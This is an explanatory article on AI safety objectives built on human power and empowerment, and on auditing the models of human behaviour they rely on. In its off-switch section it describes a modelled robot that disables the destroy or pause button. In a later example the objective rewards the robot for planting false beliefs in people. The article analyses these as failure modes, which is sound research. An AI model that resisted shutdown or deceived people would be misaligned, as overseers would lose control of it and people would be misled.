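# Auditing predictions of human ability and behaviour in AI safety objectives

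## What these objectives compute and where predictions about people enter

An AI system that plans has an objective, a number it computes for the likely results of each possible action and tries to make large. Some AI safety researchers propose objectives that refer directly to people, such as how much they are able to do or how well they live. A system with such an objective has to predict human behaviour, because an action's effect on someone depends on how they respond to it. If the predictions are wrong, the system can leave people worse off while still computing a high score. Auditing the predictions means checking them, and the decisions that rely on them, against real people.

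So far these objectives exist mostly as mathematics and small simulations. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, placed a simulated robot and a simulated person on a small grid, with a locked door between the person and the square they wanted to reach. The robot had no information about which square that was. Its objective rewarded it for widening the range of squares the person could reach, and in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. In training, the simulated person acted on the same policy that the robot used to predict them, so the prediction was guaranteed to be right, which it would not be in a home.

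So take a home. A person is about to spend the morning in either the garden or the workshop, and both doors are locked. The two keys look alike and lie in a kitchen drawer. A robot assistant, which doesn't know where the person wants to go, can fetch the keys and unlock both doors, or it can leave the person to do it. Its gripper is clumsy: it succeeds 95 times in 100, and otherwise it drops the keys behind the drawer and nobody goes anywhere. The person, for their part, may pick up the wrong key, and with no time to go back they settle for whichever door it opens. (The numbers here and below are invented.)

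To choose an action, the assistant needs a world model, the part of an AI system that predicts what happens next from the current state and everyone's actions. A state is a description of how things are at one moment (keys in the drawer, doors locked, person in the hall), and an action is something that somebody can do in that state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. To plan, the assistant runs each candidate action through the world model, scores the predicted futures, and takes an action whose futures score well. The world model can't predict what follows from "leave them to it" without also predicting what the person will do. The part of the world model that predicts what people do is called the human model.

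### Predicting a choice

In this literature the human model is usually a goal-conditioned human policy, which gives the probability of each human action in each state for each goal the person might have. The assistant can use it without knowing the person's actual goal, because it has a separate forecast for each possible goal, such as one for a person who wants the garden and another for a person who wants the workshop.

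The commonest way to fill in the probabilities is the Boltzmann rule. It makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a) = exp(beta × Q(a)) / (sum of exp(beta × Q(b)) over all available actions b)

Q(a) is the value of action a, here the chance that it gets the person to their goal. Beta, the rationality parameter, is how reliably the person picks the better action. For someone who wants to get into the garden, the garden key has value 1 and the workshop key has value 0. With beta at 2, the chance that they take the garden key is exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1), or 7.39 / 8.39, which is 0.88. The chance is 0.50 at beta 0, where the person chooses at random, and 0.98 at beta 4.

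The assistant's choice depends on these numbers. Fetching works with probability 0.95, so the assistant should fetch at beta 2 and stay put at beta 4, with the switch at a beta of about 2.94. Suppose the human model sets beta to 4 but the person's real choices fit a beta of 2. The assistant then stays put and gives the morning a score of 0.98, when the person's real chance of success is 0.88 and fetching would have raised it to 0.95.

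*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the Boltzmann rule using information theory. Suppose a modeller knows only that someone's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best. Among all the probability distributions that fit this description, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, so it adds no further assumptions about the person. A wider margin gives a lower beta, and a negative beta describes someone who favours the worse option. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites the rule's use outside robotics to explain how people bet and what they look at in advertisements.

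The Boltzmann rule treats every error as a random slip, but real errors are often persistent. It also counts near-copies as separate options, so adding a third key, as useless as the wrong one, lowers the chance of taking the right key from 0.88 to 0.79 at beta 2. To account for persistent errors, Heitzig and Potham mix the rule with a habitual policy. Suppose the person grabs the garden key out of habit three times in ten, whatever they want that morning, and otherwise follows the rule at beta 2. Their chance of reaching the garden when they want it is then 0.92, but their chance of reaching the workshop when they want that is only 0.62. No single beta gives both probabilities. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) addresses the same problem with a model that covers systematic errors and adapts to the individual over a short episode. In that paper's experiments, the model predicted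 people better than the Boltzmann rule did.

### What people can do and what they will do

The 0.88 in the example is an ability, the probability that the person reaches a goal if they pursue it. Leaving habit aside, it is the same for the garden and the workshop. A propensity is what the person tends to do, given the goals they happen to have. If they want the garden on nine mornings out of ten and the workshop on the other, they will end up in the workshop on about 20 percent of mornings, and on more than half of those they wanted the garden but took the wrong key. An observer who only counted how often the person ended up in each place would learn very little about how well they can get into the workshop when they want to.

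Philosophers have worked on the same distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Abilities* (2010) sets out the "conditional analysis", on which a person has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. A person can therefore have an ability without using it. Jaster (2020) argues in *Agents' Abilities* that this analysis is too simple, and that having an ability means succeeding in a sufficient proportion of possible situations. This is close to the success rate that the objectives compute.

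The encyclopedia entry also distinguishes general from specific ability. A trained tennis player who has no racquet and is miles from a court has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability. The objectives score something like specific ability, because each score is for a particular state. Hiding a person's keys lowers the score, even though the person still knows how to open a door. A skills test under good conditions measures something closer to general ability, so an auditor who uses it to estimate specific ability will probably overestimate what people can do at home.

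An objective that rewards agency, meaning people's power to achieve what they set out to do, depends mainly on their abilities. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe the calculation as counterfactual. For each goal on a list, the system computes how likely the person would be to attain it if they pursued it, then combines the results. The score for a given morning is the same whether the person wants the garden on nine mornings in ten or on one.

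A person's computed ability still depends on other people's propensities. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) hold one person's goal fixed when computing that person's ability, and average over the goals everyone else might have. Suppose a housemate takes the garden key along on a run one morning in five. The key is then at home with probability 0.8, so the person's chance of reaching the garden without the assistant's help is 0.8 × 0.88, or 0.70. If the assistant instead gives equal weight to the housemate's two possible goals, running and staying in, it gets 0.44, which would be right if the housemate ran every other morning. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version does weight possible goals equally. Equal weighting is a reasonable way to stay neutral about what a person should want, but it predicts other people's behaviour poorly.

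Forecasting a person's future abilities also requires predicting their behaviour. If the workshop contains a bench saw, for example, an injury would reduce what the person can do for years. A system whose objective includes later ability therefore has to predict whether they will use the saw and how safely. Heitzig and Potham expect, without a formal proof, that their robot would provide the means of self-harm only if it predicted that the person would most probably not harm themselves. Forecasts of welfare depend on both ability and propensity throughout. A morning in the garden, for instance, benefits the person only if they can get there and do go.

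The idea of judging people's situation by what they are able to do comes from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. His lecture *Equality of What?* (1979) describes a disabled person who has the same goods as everyone else and, thanks to a cheerful disposition, is just as content. Counting goods or measuring satisfaction would miss the fact that this person cannot move about as others can, so Sen proposed looking at "basic capabilities", meaning whether a person can do certain basic things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Capability Approach* (2011) explains that the approach that grew from this distinguishes functionings, the things a person has achieved, from capabilities, the things they could achieve if they chose to. Someone who could vote but stays at home has the capability without the functioning, while someone who has the legal right to vote but no transport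 to a polling station 200 kilometres away has neither. How far goods turn into capabilities depends on personal, social and environmental "conversion factors" that vary greatly between people, so an AI system that aims at capabilities would have to predict the effects of these factors for each person.

### Four places where an error can enter

The human model can be wrong about which actions a person can take, how reliably they choose, and what they believe about others and about the AI. The system can also count the wrong goals.

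If the drawer sticks and the person has arthritis, a human model that lists "open the drawer" among their actions overstates their abilities at any beta. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines how a robot that learns what someone wants from their choices goes wrong when it is mistaken about their options. For example, what the robot should infer from a shopper taking a pack of peanuts depends on what else the shopper could have taken. In the study's most extreme case, the robot's mistaken list of options makes the person's choice look like the worst possible one for their true goal, so the robot shifts its estimate strongly towards the opposite goal.

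*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) recommends guessing low when setting beta, the person's assumed reliability. When a robot infers goals, too high a beta leads to poor inferences about people who err, while a low one remains a good choice even if the person is optimal. This advice does not carry over to the keys example, where too high a beta leaves people without help they need, and too low a beta makes a clumsy robot do what they would have done better themselves.

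The form of the model matters as well as the number. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who heads for a nearby reward because they do not look far enough ahead to see a larger one. Under a Boltzmann model, this choice is evidence that the nearby reward is about as good as the larger one. In the study's simulated environments, the damage from assuming the wrong kind of irrationality was much larger than the differences between kinds when the robot had the correct model.

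An assistant can fail by misjudging what a person believes it will do, even when it has everything else right. If the person thinks the robot is going to the drawer, they will wait in the hall. If the robot predicts that the person will go, it will wait too, and neither will go. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 model assumes that people expect the worst action the robot has not ruled out by a binding commitment. They say this assumption is "not for realism" but to give the robot a reason to make commitments. If an auditor finds that real people are more trusting, the model's predictions are inaccurate, but because of a deliberate design choice.

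The sum also depends on how the goals are listed. Heitzig and Potham point out in their 2026 paper that some goals come in many more variations than others. A list with twenty spots in the garden and one entry for the workshop gives the garden door twenty times the weight in the sum. Observing people can show that a list leaves out something they want, but it is hard to see how it could settle how finely to divide the garden. Sen faced the same difficulty with capabilities and thought their weights would have to rest partly on each society's conventions. Capability theorists also disagree on whether harmful abilities, such as being able to pollute, belong on the list at all.

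### What an audit compares

An audit compares the human model's predictions with what people do, and the system's decisions with what would have served those people best. A system can do well on one comparison and badly on the other. In the key example, estimating beta as 3.5 when it is 6 is a large error, but it has no consequences because the assistant rightly stays put at either value. Estimating beta as 3.1 when it is 2.8 is a small error that leads to the wrong decision, although the person loses less than one percentage point because beta is so close to the switching point. The harmful errors are those that are large and also put the estimate on the wrong side of the switching point.

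*Human-Oriented World Model* (Hou, Mou and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division in a so far purely conceptual framework for assistive systems. One component forecasts how a person will develop under each available kind of support, a separate policy selects the support, and researchers assess the forecasts separately from the outcomes for the person. Predictions of ability need a further step because records of ordinary behaviour mostly show what people tend to do. To learn how often someone can reach the workshop, an auditor needs records of mornings when that person tries to get there.

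The proponents of these objectives take the accuracy of predictions about people seriously. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their results apply to a real person only to the extent that the model of that person is accurate. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate world models, leading to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour. They call for independent attempts to make the approach fail.

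Designers disagree about how much an objective should rely on a model of human behaviour because they disagree about what happens when that model is wrong. Heitzig and Potham model human behaviour explicitly, including mistakes, and reward the system for what the modelled person can attain. Work on empowerment, the starting point of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), measures people's options by how much their actions can influence later states, without modelling their mistakes. In assistance games, the setting of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot starts without knowing the person's goal and infers it from their actions, using a model of how people act.

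## Rewarding human power through an explicit model of human behaviour

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, doubt that an AI system should depend on beliefs about what people currently want. People's goals change, and their behaviour may not reveal those goals, no matter how much of it the system observes. Heitzig and Potham propose a robot (their word for any AI system that acts) that holds no beliefs about anyone's actual goals and tries to increase people's power to attain whatever goals they might have. Their working hypothesis is that this is enough to make a system both safe and useful.

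The robot still has to know how people with a given goal behave. Heitzig and Potham think it could learn a list of possible goals from statistics about people in general, with no data on what any one person wants. This would reduce the data needed on goals, but probably reduce the data needed on behaviour by less, since two people who want the same thing can differ greatly in how reliably they get it.

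A goal in this framework is a set of states. For example, the goal "be in the garden" is the set of all states in which the person is in the garden. Together, the goals must cover every state, so that at least one is attained at any moment. This keeps a person's score from falling below zero.

### From a single goal to a long-term score

The starting point is goal-attainment capability, C, a discounted version of the ability in the keys example. For a person h, a goal g and a state s:

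C(s, g) = 1 if g holds in s; otherwise gamma_h × (the expected value of C(s', g) over the possible next states s')

C is 0 if the episode ends before the goal is reached. Gamma_h is a little below 1, so goals that take longer to reach count for less. The formula uses the human policy both for person h with goal g and for everyone else, averaged over their possible goals. It also uses the robot's policy, because the robot's help affects the chance of success.

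Heitzig and Potham derive as much of this as they can from axioms. C may depend only on the probabilities of what happens. It must be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach and one exactly when the goal holds, and it must follow step by step from the values of the next states. These requirements leave some freedom in how to transform the expected value. Heitzig and Potham use the simplest option, which they call a pragmatic choice.

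Individual power, I, combines the values of C for all the goals on the list:

I(s) = log2 of the sum over goals g of C(s, g)^zeta

The sum follows from requiring that relabelling goals changes nothing, that unreachable goals add nothing, and that a goal equally attainable in two states does not affect which state ranks higher. Each term must be a power of C with an exponent above 1 because two further axioms require that a person gains power when attainability shifts from a harder goal to an easier one, and that delaying everything equally never changes a ranking. The logarithm follows from requiring that power add up across unrelated situations.

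The exponent zeta represents a preference for reliability. When zeta is 2, two outcomes that a person can bring about for certain are worth 1 bit, while four that they can bring about with probability 0.5 each are worth 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, mainly because it gives the formulas convenient symmetries. In the keys example, counting only the two rooms and ignoring discounting, a person who finds the right key with probability 0.88 has log2(2 × 0.88²), or 0.63 bits. If the robot fetches the keys, the probability is 0.95, which gives log2(2 × 0.95²), or 0.85 bits.

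Aggregate power, P, combines the people:

P(s) = −log2 of the sum over people h of 2^(−xi × I_h(s))

The main axiom here is a focus on the disempowered, which requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population leave P unchanged. Together with a requirement of inequality aversion and the rule about equal delays, it forces the exponential form. Xi sets the strength of that aversion. When xi is 1, two people with 1 bit each have an aggregate power P of exactly 0. If the robot takes away one person's last choice, leaving them with 0 bits, P falls below 0 however powerful the other becomes. When xi is 2, even unlimited gains for three others could not make up for that loss. The trade-offs are milder among people with many options. When xi is 1, the robot may take one option from a person if it gives two to someone equally well off.

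Long-term power, L, covers the future from time t onwards:

L(s) = −log2 of the expected value of (the sum over times u from t on of gamma_r^(u−t) × 2^(−eta × P(s_u)))^rho

For this stage, the axioms allow indifference to, a liking for, or an aversion to power that is uneven over time. Heitzig and Potham choose aversion, with strength eta, and also choose aversion to uncertainty, with strength rho. Gamma_r is the robot's own discount factor.

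I and P add no predictions, so any prediction errors in them come from C. L adds a prediction because it takes an expected value over everything that might happen next, including what people will do. The human policy must therefore describe what people tend to do as well as what they can do. None of the axioms concerns the accuracy of that policy, so they justify the formula equally well whether its predictions are good or bad.

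Finally, the robot scores each action a by Q(a), which is −log2 of the expected value of 2^(−L(s')) over the states s' that may follow. This expectation uses the human policy again, to predict people's immediate response. The robot then picks an action at random, with probability proportional to 2^(beta_r × Q(a)). Beta_r has the same role for the robot as beta has for a modelled person. With an infinite beta_r, the robot would always take the highest-scoring action, and Heitzig and Potham deliberately keep beta_r finite.

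### The modelled person

The 2026 formulas take the human policy as given. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper specifies one, the mixture of habit and Boltzmann choice described earlier, in which people act out of habit with probability nu. Nu and beta may vary with the situation. As an illustration rather than a measurement, Heitzig and Potham suppose that people err between 0.1 and 5 percent of the time, which corresponds to a beta between about 3 and 7.

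The Boltzmann rule uses the person's own estimates of how well each action would serve their goal. The person has fixed beliefs about what other people will do, which may be wrong, and assumes the robot will do the worst thing it has not ruled out. The robot therefore computes two success rates. The first is the person's cautious estimate, which guides their choices. The second is the robot's own estimate of how often those choices will succeed, given what it plans to do. Only the second counts towards the person's power.

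An example in the paper's supplement shows the purpose of the caution. A robot can do task A or task B, and a person who wants one of them has two buttons. If the robot makes no commitment, the modelled person expects the wrong task whichever button they press, so they press one at random. Each goal then succeeds half the time, and at zeta 2 the person's power is −1 bit (the 2025 version allows negative scores). If the robot always does A, the person has 0 bits, because one goal is certain to succeed. If it commits to doing A after one button and B after the other, the person has log2(2p²) bits, where p is their chance of pressing the right one.

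The robot therefore gains by making a binding promise if p is above 0.71, and it doesn't have to guess which task the person wants. If the human model predicts that the person is less reliable than that, the robot scores higher by choosing the task itself.

These results hold under a weaker assumption than the worst case. Heitzig and Potham note that using an average over the robot's possible actions instead would not change the button example. The 2026 paper proves a more general result, that a fully optimising robot does best to commit itself at the outset to the policy it would have followed anyway. The proof assumes only that the person is perfectly rational and gives some probability to every action the robot has not ruled out. The 2026 formulas also no longer include the worst case, although an appendix still describes the example human model as designed to give the robot the right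 incentives.

An auditor of the 2025 version can test the modelled habits, reliability and beliefs about other people against real behaviour, but Heitzig and Potham did not intend the worst-case expectation to be realistic.

The assumption can still spoil other measurements. Suppose people do fairly well with unlabelled buttons because they guess what the robot will do. The model gives both buttons a value of zero, so it predicts chance performance at any beta, and an estimate of beta from such data would be meaningless. Auditors would do better to test situations where the robot has already committed to a single action, because the worst case and the actual case are then the same. They should also check how the assumption affects the robot's decisions, since a robot that underestimates people's trust may spend time on promises they don't need.

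Even with every parameter fixed, the 2025 model can give more than one prediction. The supplement describes a person who can keep taking a rewarding action or leave for a place with no rewards. How much the rewarding action is worth to them depends on how well they will choose later. At a beta of 0.275, three probabilities of choosing it are consistent with the equations. At the lowest, the person expects to choose badly soon and so sees little point in choosing well now. An auditor would have to check which solution the robot's software had found. The 2026 paper rules this problem out by assuming, for simplicity, that no state recurs.

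### Menus, confirmations and off switches

Several of the behaviours that Heitzig and Potham derive are consequences of human error. A robot that expected perfect choices would offer as many options as it could. Suppose instead that it offers k options, each leading to a different goal, to a person who follows the Boltzmann rule. The option they want has value 1 and the others have value 0, so they pick the right one with probability e^beta / (e^beta + k − 1). Their power is

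I = log2 k + zeta × log2(e^beta) − zeta × log2(e^beta + k − 1)

Adding options raises the first term and makes the last one cost more. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives e^beta + k − 1 = zeta × k, and so

k = (e^beta − 1) / (zeta − 1)

With beta and zeta both at 2, the best menu has six options. Heitzig and Potham describe this as a robot that avoids overwhelming people, but the formula is less protective than that suggests. The modelled person gets what they want only 60 percent of the time with six options, against 88 percent with two, yet the longer menu scores higher, at 1.09 bits against 0.63. For more reliable people the best menu is much longer, and at zeta 2 their success rate on it falls towards one half. A designer who finds this unacceptable can raise zeta. The result also depends on the Boltzmann rule, which treats every extra option as another equally tempting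 mistake. That seems doubtful for a sensibly sorted menu.

Asking for confirmation works in a similar way. A person wants the robot to do A or B and gives the wrong order with probability epsilon. The robot decides in advance that it will act once it has received the same order k times in a row, and that it will start again if the orders disagree. In each round the person gets the right result with probability R = (1 − epsilon)^k and the wrong one with probability W = epsilon^k. Each order takes one time step, so a whole round brings a discount of D = gamma_h^k. Summing over the possible rounds gives

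C = D × R / (1 − D × (1 − R − W))

At an error rate of 10 percent and a discount factor of 0.99, C is 0.891 for one order, 0.964 for two and 0.958 for three, so the robot asks for confirmation once and then obeys. It never refuses indefinitely, because a person whose orders have no effect has no power. As the error rate rises, the robot at first asks more questions and then fewer, because an error-prone person also fails to confirm correct orders.

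In the 2025 paper, the robot asks back twice in the same situation. The only difference is that the earlier formula did not discount the first round of orders. Both calculations are for a robot that cares only about the person's present power. Heitzig and Potham expect a robot that also values later power to ask more often, because a person who has not yet made an irreversible choice still has the power to make it.

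Of these cases, the pause and destroy buttons matter most for safety. In the toy model, a person can attain more goals while the robot is running than while it is paused or destroyed. Working buttons give the person extra power because they might want to pause or destroy the robot. The robot decides which buttons to leave working, and it assumes a fixed probability per time step that the person will press each one.

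Heitzig and Potham report a case in which the person has a power of 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it. The calculation treats these figures as effective numbers of attainable goals, although the text presents them as bits. The robot disables the destroy button if it estimates a non-negligible chance that the button will be used, because destruction would be permanent. It leaves the pause button working only if it estimates that the person's probability of pressing it is below about 1 in 11 per step.

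By the same formulas, if the robot's help doubled the number of goals from 50 to 100, the limit would be about 1 in 100. A robot that considers itself very useful, or that overestimates how often people would pause it, will therefore disable the pause button. The faulty prediction would concern people's propensity, so no test of their abilities would uncover it.

The toy model also has no state in which the running robot does harm, so the calculation leaves out the best reason for pausing it. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding to the world model a small chance that the robot breaks down or becomes corrupted. They propose this to stop people from becoming too dependent on the robot, and the change might also make an off switch more valuable.

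Other results depend just as heavily on what the robot expects people to do. The 2025 supplement by Heitzig and Potham describes a robot that could give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. The pill gives the person an extra option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. If the person has about 100 attainable goals and the robot's discount factor is 0.99, the robot hands over the pill only if it estimates the chance that they will take it at less than about one in a million per step. Testing such a small probability would take an enormous number of observations of human behaviour.

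The objective can also reward deception. In another example, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If their beliefs about each other are correct, one defects and always succeeds, while the other succeeds a third of the time. If each wrongly believes that the other will defect, both cooperate, and each succeeds three quarters of the time. With zeta = 2 and xi = 1, P is about −1.8 with the false beliefs and −3.3 with the true ones, so the robot has a reason to plant the false beliefs if it can. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether this is undesirable, since it raises aggregate power. They suggest that penalizing the gap between people's beliefs about each other and the robot's own predictions could discourage it.

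### The gridworld test

All of these results come from calculation, and the only experiment is the small grid with the key and the locked door. The robot's software first learned how the simulated person would head for each open square. It then held those policies fixed while it learned its own, with the person's power over all the open squares as its reward. Zeta was 2, xi was 1 and beta_r ended at 5. Exploration bonuses helped train both agents, and an extra reward for getting closer to the target sped up the simulated person's learning.

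The five training runs used the same map and a single simulated person, and differed only in their random seeds. Heitzig and Potham report no comparison with a robot that pursues another objective. The map is also an easy test of the human model. Nobody can reach a square behind a locked door, however reliably they walk, so a robot using almost any reasonable model of the person would favour unlocking it. The experiment shows that the learning method can find a sequence of steps whose benefit comes late, but it provides hardly any evidence about what the robot would do with a wrong human model, or about real people.

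In August 2026 Heitzig and Potham announced a companion paper on estimating their scores at scale and validating the approach empirically, but it does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. The closest follow-up is the November paper by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, which consists of theory and simulations of 50,000 randomly generated one-step situations. The simulated person always takes the action most likely to attain their goal, so the simulations do not test a model of human error. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also point out that the counterfactual probabilities needed to calculate human power cannot be obtained from records of use. They do not claim that human power is a safe objective by itself, and they announce a further manuscript on how a robot could game its own list of goals.

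### Wishful thinking and softened optimisation

Heitzig and Potham warn that "convenient" but inaccurate world models would lead to "wishful thinking", and this applies above all to the model of human behaviour. Their 2025 paper singles out the weight of habit, the habits themselves, beta, and people's beliefs about one another. The 2026 paper adds the world model's level of detail and the list of goals.

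Letting beta vary with the situation also gives the robot an incentive to bring about situations in which its model rates people as more reliable. This is helpful if the ratings are right, since people may well choose better when they are rested or unhurried. But if some ratings are too high, the same incentive can lead the robot to favour situations in which it overestimates people's reliability.

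A finite beta_r is a partial remedy. Heitzig and Potham describe it as a compromise between the risk of taking actions that reduce human power by the robot's own measure and the risk of taking actions that only seem to increase it. It gives considerable protection against small errors but very little against large ones. At a beta_r of 5, the value in the gridworld test, overrating an action by a tenth of a bit makes the robot favour it by a factor of 1.4, while overrating it by a full bit raises that factor to 32.

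It is also risky, because a robot that sometimes takes low-scoring actions will occasionally take a disastrous one. The 2025 supplement considers a robot that opens a series of boxes containing switches, a growing share of which would destroy the world. A lower beta_r gives the robot reason to stop opening boxes sooner, but also makes it more likely to open another by mistake. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot might plan as if its future self were error-prone and then act with a higher beta_r.

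They also mention using long-term power as a constraint, so that the robot could pursue another task as long as it did not expect human power to decline. A constraint would remove the pressure to keep raising the score, but the robot would still use the same human model to check whether the constraint was met. Setting beta_r sensibly would require an estimate of the size of that model's errors in bits, and neither paper gives a method for obtaining one.

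## Measuring people's options without modelling their mistakes

A robot that predicts people's mistakes can underrate them and, as in the button example, take away a choice they would have handled well.

Some researchers therefore leave mistakes out and measure people's options, such as which doors open and which rooms they can reach. An engineer can check these by trying the doors, without estimating a rationality parameter (beta) or listing people's goals. The score also can't fall just because the system lowers its estimate of someone's competence, so the system has one less reason to take decisions away from people.

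### Empowerment as channel capacity

The standard measure of options is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. They treated the world as a communication channel, with a person's actions as the input and the resulting state as the output. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information the actions can carry about the state. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give a definition equivalent to this:

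E(s) = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions in s, of H(S') − H(S' | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(S') is an observer's uncertainty about the resulting state before seeing the person's actions A, and H(S' | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is called mutual information. The maximum is used only for the calculation, and nobody has to act in the way that achieves it.

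Suppose that, on the morning with the two keys, both lie side by side in the drawer. The person can take either key, and each opens a different door. If they are equally likely to take either, an observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about where the person will end up. Seeing which key they take removes all of that uncertainty, so their empowerment is 1 bit.

Suppose that the keys are reversed on one morning in ten and the person can't tell. Each action leads to its usual room with probability 0.9, which leaves the observer with 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. Empowerment is zero if the keys are reversed half the time, but it returns to 1 bit if they are always reversed, because each action again determines the outcome. Someone who trusted the usual positions would then end up in the wrong room every morning and still have full empowerment.

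### Using it to assist people

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposed empowerment as a general guide for robots, with aims similar to those of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws. The robot looks after its own empowerment, which gives it a reason to keep itself working, and the human's, which gives it a reason to protect them. It also tries to keep its own state responsive to the human's actions. It needs no explicit understanding of human language or conventions, but Salge and Polani supported the proposal only with proof-of-principle scenarios.

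Exact channel capacity takes too long to compute while a person waits, so Du and colleagues used a rough substitute. Their software simulates several runs of random actions from the current state and measures how widely the end states spread. It multiplies this spread by a weight and adds the result to the assistant's ordinary reward.

The first test used a grid where blocks hemmed in a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know which square the person wanted to reach. In trials with the person in the centre, an assistant that inferred the goal from a list of two succeeded every time if the true goal was on the list, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. If the true goal wasn't on the list, the assistant succeeded 55 percent of the time. It would sometimes put a block on the true goal, and the person then waited beside it, giving no further clues. An assistant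 that counted the distinct states within reach succeeded every time, though the person needed 4.8 steps. With the spread measure, the person needed 6.7 steps.

Du and colleagues then recruited 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a landing craft with thrusters. A software copilot could alter the player's commands. Players landed successfully 17 percent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 percent with one that also received the empowerment bonus, mainly because the second copilot kept the craft steady. But when the bonus had too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

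*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaces the random actions with the person's own behaviour. Its measure, effective empowerment, is the mutual information between what the person does now and the state some time later, added up over an episode. One neural network learns to predict later states from the current state and the person's action, and another learns to predict them from the current state alone. The average gap between their predictions estimates how much information the action carries about later states. The assistant learns by trial and error, with this gap as its reward.

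With two blocks on the grid, this method eventually did about as well as the one from Du and colleagues. With five or more, it did much better, while the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested their method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. As on the grid, no real people took part, and the cook was a simulation that had learned by imitation. In one kitchen layout, the team scored 91, compared with 69 with a random assistant and 39 with one that inferred the cook's reward. In another, the assistant learned to hold back its onion until the cook had put one in a pot, although a different pot was nearly full. Waiting gave the cook's action more effect, but a cook in a hurry might have preferred the assistant to use the nearly full pot.

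Myers and colleagues' guarantee depends on a human model, although they present the method as not needing one. They prove that, over a long enough horizon, the person's average reward is at least (e / beta) times the square root of effective empowerment. The proof assumes that the person follows the Boltzmann rule and that their possible rewards are spread evenly over all states.

Effective empowerment also measures propensity more than ability. Suppose the person wants the garden on nine mornings in ten and never takes the wrong key. Their choice is easy to guess, so they score only 0.47 bits for the morning. If their beta is 2, they go to the workshop by mistake more often than they go to the garden by mistake, and their score rises to 0.71 bits. Someone who picked keys at random would score the full 1 bit. An auditor who found a high score would have to check whether it came from the person's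 control or their mistakes.

### Language models that stop at a decision

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to coding assistants that suggest the next piece of a program. They wanted the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. They cut an existing program at a random point and use a language model to estimate how likely the text after the cut is. They then train the assistant to write the longest stretch of that text whose total probability stays above a threshold, and then stop. Predictable text carries little information, so the programmer gives up little influence by not typing it.

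The language model is a human model here because it predicts what the programmer would type. Ellis and colleagues explain that an exact calculation would need the programmer's true policy, which they don't have. Another language model, Gemma 3, generated the training programs and also played the programmer in the main simulated tests. In those tests, the share of problems solved was on average 192 percent higher with the method than with a conventionally trained assistant.

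The study with people was smaller and had a more modest result. Eighteen participants tried the assistant and an untrained version of the same model with a cap on suggestion length, and 14 preferred the trained one. Participants accepted 8.1 percent of the trained assistant's suggestions, against 6.2 percent of the untrained version's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant also made far fewer suggestions, which were about half as long, so some participants may have preferred it because it interrupted them less. The published comparison covers what people preferred and accepted, so it doesn't show whether they solved more problems.

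The best threshold may also differ between simulated and real programmers. In the main simulations, the assistant learned from stretches of text with a probability of at least 80 percent. Ellis and colleagues lowered this to about 6 percent for the study with people, after participants in a pilot tended to prefer the lower threshold. The method can't distinguish a surprising design decision from a surprising typing error, because it considers only how likely the text is.

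### The perfect user inside the measure

Channel capacity also contains an implicit human model. Because the formula takes a maximum over all ways of choosing actions, it assumes a person who can use every option perfectly. In the keys example, the person's empowerment is 1 bit if the robot doesn't help, and 0.95 bits if it fetches the keys, because it drops them one time in twenty. The robot therefore doesn't help, whatever the person's beta. Someone with a beta of 2 then reaches the right room 88 percent of the time, when the robot's help would have raised that to 95 percent. Someone who can't tell the keys apart at all gets there half the time.

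Heitzig and Potham compare empowerment with their own measure, human power, when one person makes a single choice and each outcome counts as a goal. If the person always takes the action most likely to reach their goal, and zeta is 1, human power is at least as large as empowerment. For example, when the keys lie the wrong way round one morning in ten, human power is log2(0.9 + 0.9), or 0.85 bits, and empowerment is 0.53 bits. For higher values of zeta, human power is at least as large as a version of empowerment that subtracts (zeta − 1) × H(S' | A) inside the maximum, as a penalty for unreliable outcomes.

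The inequality no longer holds once the person makes mistakes, because mistakes lower human power but don't change empowerment. With the keys in their usual places and a beta of 2, human power at zeta 1 is log2(0.88 + 0.88), or 0.82 bits, while empowerment is 1 bit. A designer therefore can't treat empowerment as a conservative estimate of what real people can achieve.

Some defenders of empowerment, writing in online forums on AI alignment, think an AI shouldn't model human irrationality. They argue that almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more options, so an AI that protects people's options will help them whatever their goals are. It should do this using its own world model, which may be much better than theirs. Their example is a child who thinks a fence at the top of the stairs only takes away a place to go. The AI knows that a fall could kill or disable the child, which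 would remove far more options, so it puts up the fence.

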